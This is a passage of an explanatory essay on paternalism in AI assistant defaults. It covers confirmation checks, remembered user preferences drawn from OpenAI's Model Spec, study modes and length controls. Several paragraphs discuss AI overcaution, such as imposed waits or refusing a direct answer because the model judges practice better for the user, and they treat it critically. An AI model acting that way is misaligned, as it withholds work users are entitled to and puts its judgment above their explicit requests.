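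Paternalism is a much stronger objection to some defaults than to others. A 30-second wait takes time from someone who may have good reasons to hurry. Telling her that an answer is doubtful takes almost no time and gives her information she needs to make her own choice. A short answer that users can expand doesn't prevent anyone from reading more. The objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about imposed steps, but a poor one for making answers sound more certain than they are.

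Respecting the user's choice also doesn't settle cases where someone else could be harmed. If a nurse accepts a wrong dose from an AI assistant, the patient suffers. A hospital could reasonably require a check that the nurse would rather skip, just as it may require a second signature for some drugs. A school has a similar interest in how students do their homework, because the solutions are of little use unless the students learn from them.

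### Proposals between the two sides

One compromise is to ask users to think only when a mistake would be serious. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with her first if the bank details on a bill have changed. She isn't asked about every electricity bill, but she still gets a chance to stop a possible fraud.

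This works well when the risk is easy to detect. A change in bank details is a clear signal, but a question about a headache may be trivial or urgent depending on a symptom the user hasn't mentioned. A model that misjudges the stakes will interrupt people needlessly or fail to interrupt someone who needed it.

Another compromise is to let people decide in advance. In another example from the Spec, a user asks the model to order a chocolate cake, having once asked it not to let her order sweets on impulse. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order without comment or to refuse outright. The model should ask whether she means to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding. She can still order the cake, and the model asks because of her own earlier request, not because of OpenAI's views on what she should eat.

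A model can respect a user's choices only if it remembers them accurately. OpenAI now tells its models to distinguish what users said from what the model inferred, and not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. KIberblick explains that explicit instructions also outrank preferences inferred from context. So if a user asks for a direct answer, the model can't refuse because it infers that she would benefit from more practice.

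Study modes build the choice into the product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. Its system instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and researchers, made the model ask guiding questions, give hints and check understanding. Google released Guided Learning about a week later. Anthropic offers learning styles, including one for Claude Code that leaves marked gaps in the code for programmers to fill in.

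These modes largely change the model's instructions, so companies can revise them without building a new interface. Users can turn ChatGPT's study mode off as easily as they turned it on. This answers the objection that the mode is paternalistic, but it also means a student who only wants the solution can turn the mode off and get it. A school might want a version it can lock, which would let the teacher decide instead of the student.

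Length controls raise fewer objections because they don't withhold anything a user has asked for. OpenAI's verbosity and style settings help people who know what suits them, as does telling the chatbot how long an answer should be. These options are less helpful to a user who can't tell that a short answer has left out the exception that applies to her.

Testing before release could help settle some of the dispute if developers measure more than approval. They could give people answers with known errors under two possible defaults and measure both overreliance and underreliance. They could then show people their own results and ask which default they would choose. If most chose the one that had annoyed them at first, it would be hard to call that default paternalistic. If they still preferred a quick answer after seeing how it had hurt their results, the case for making them wait would be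 much weaker.
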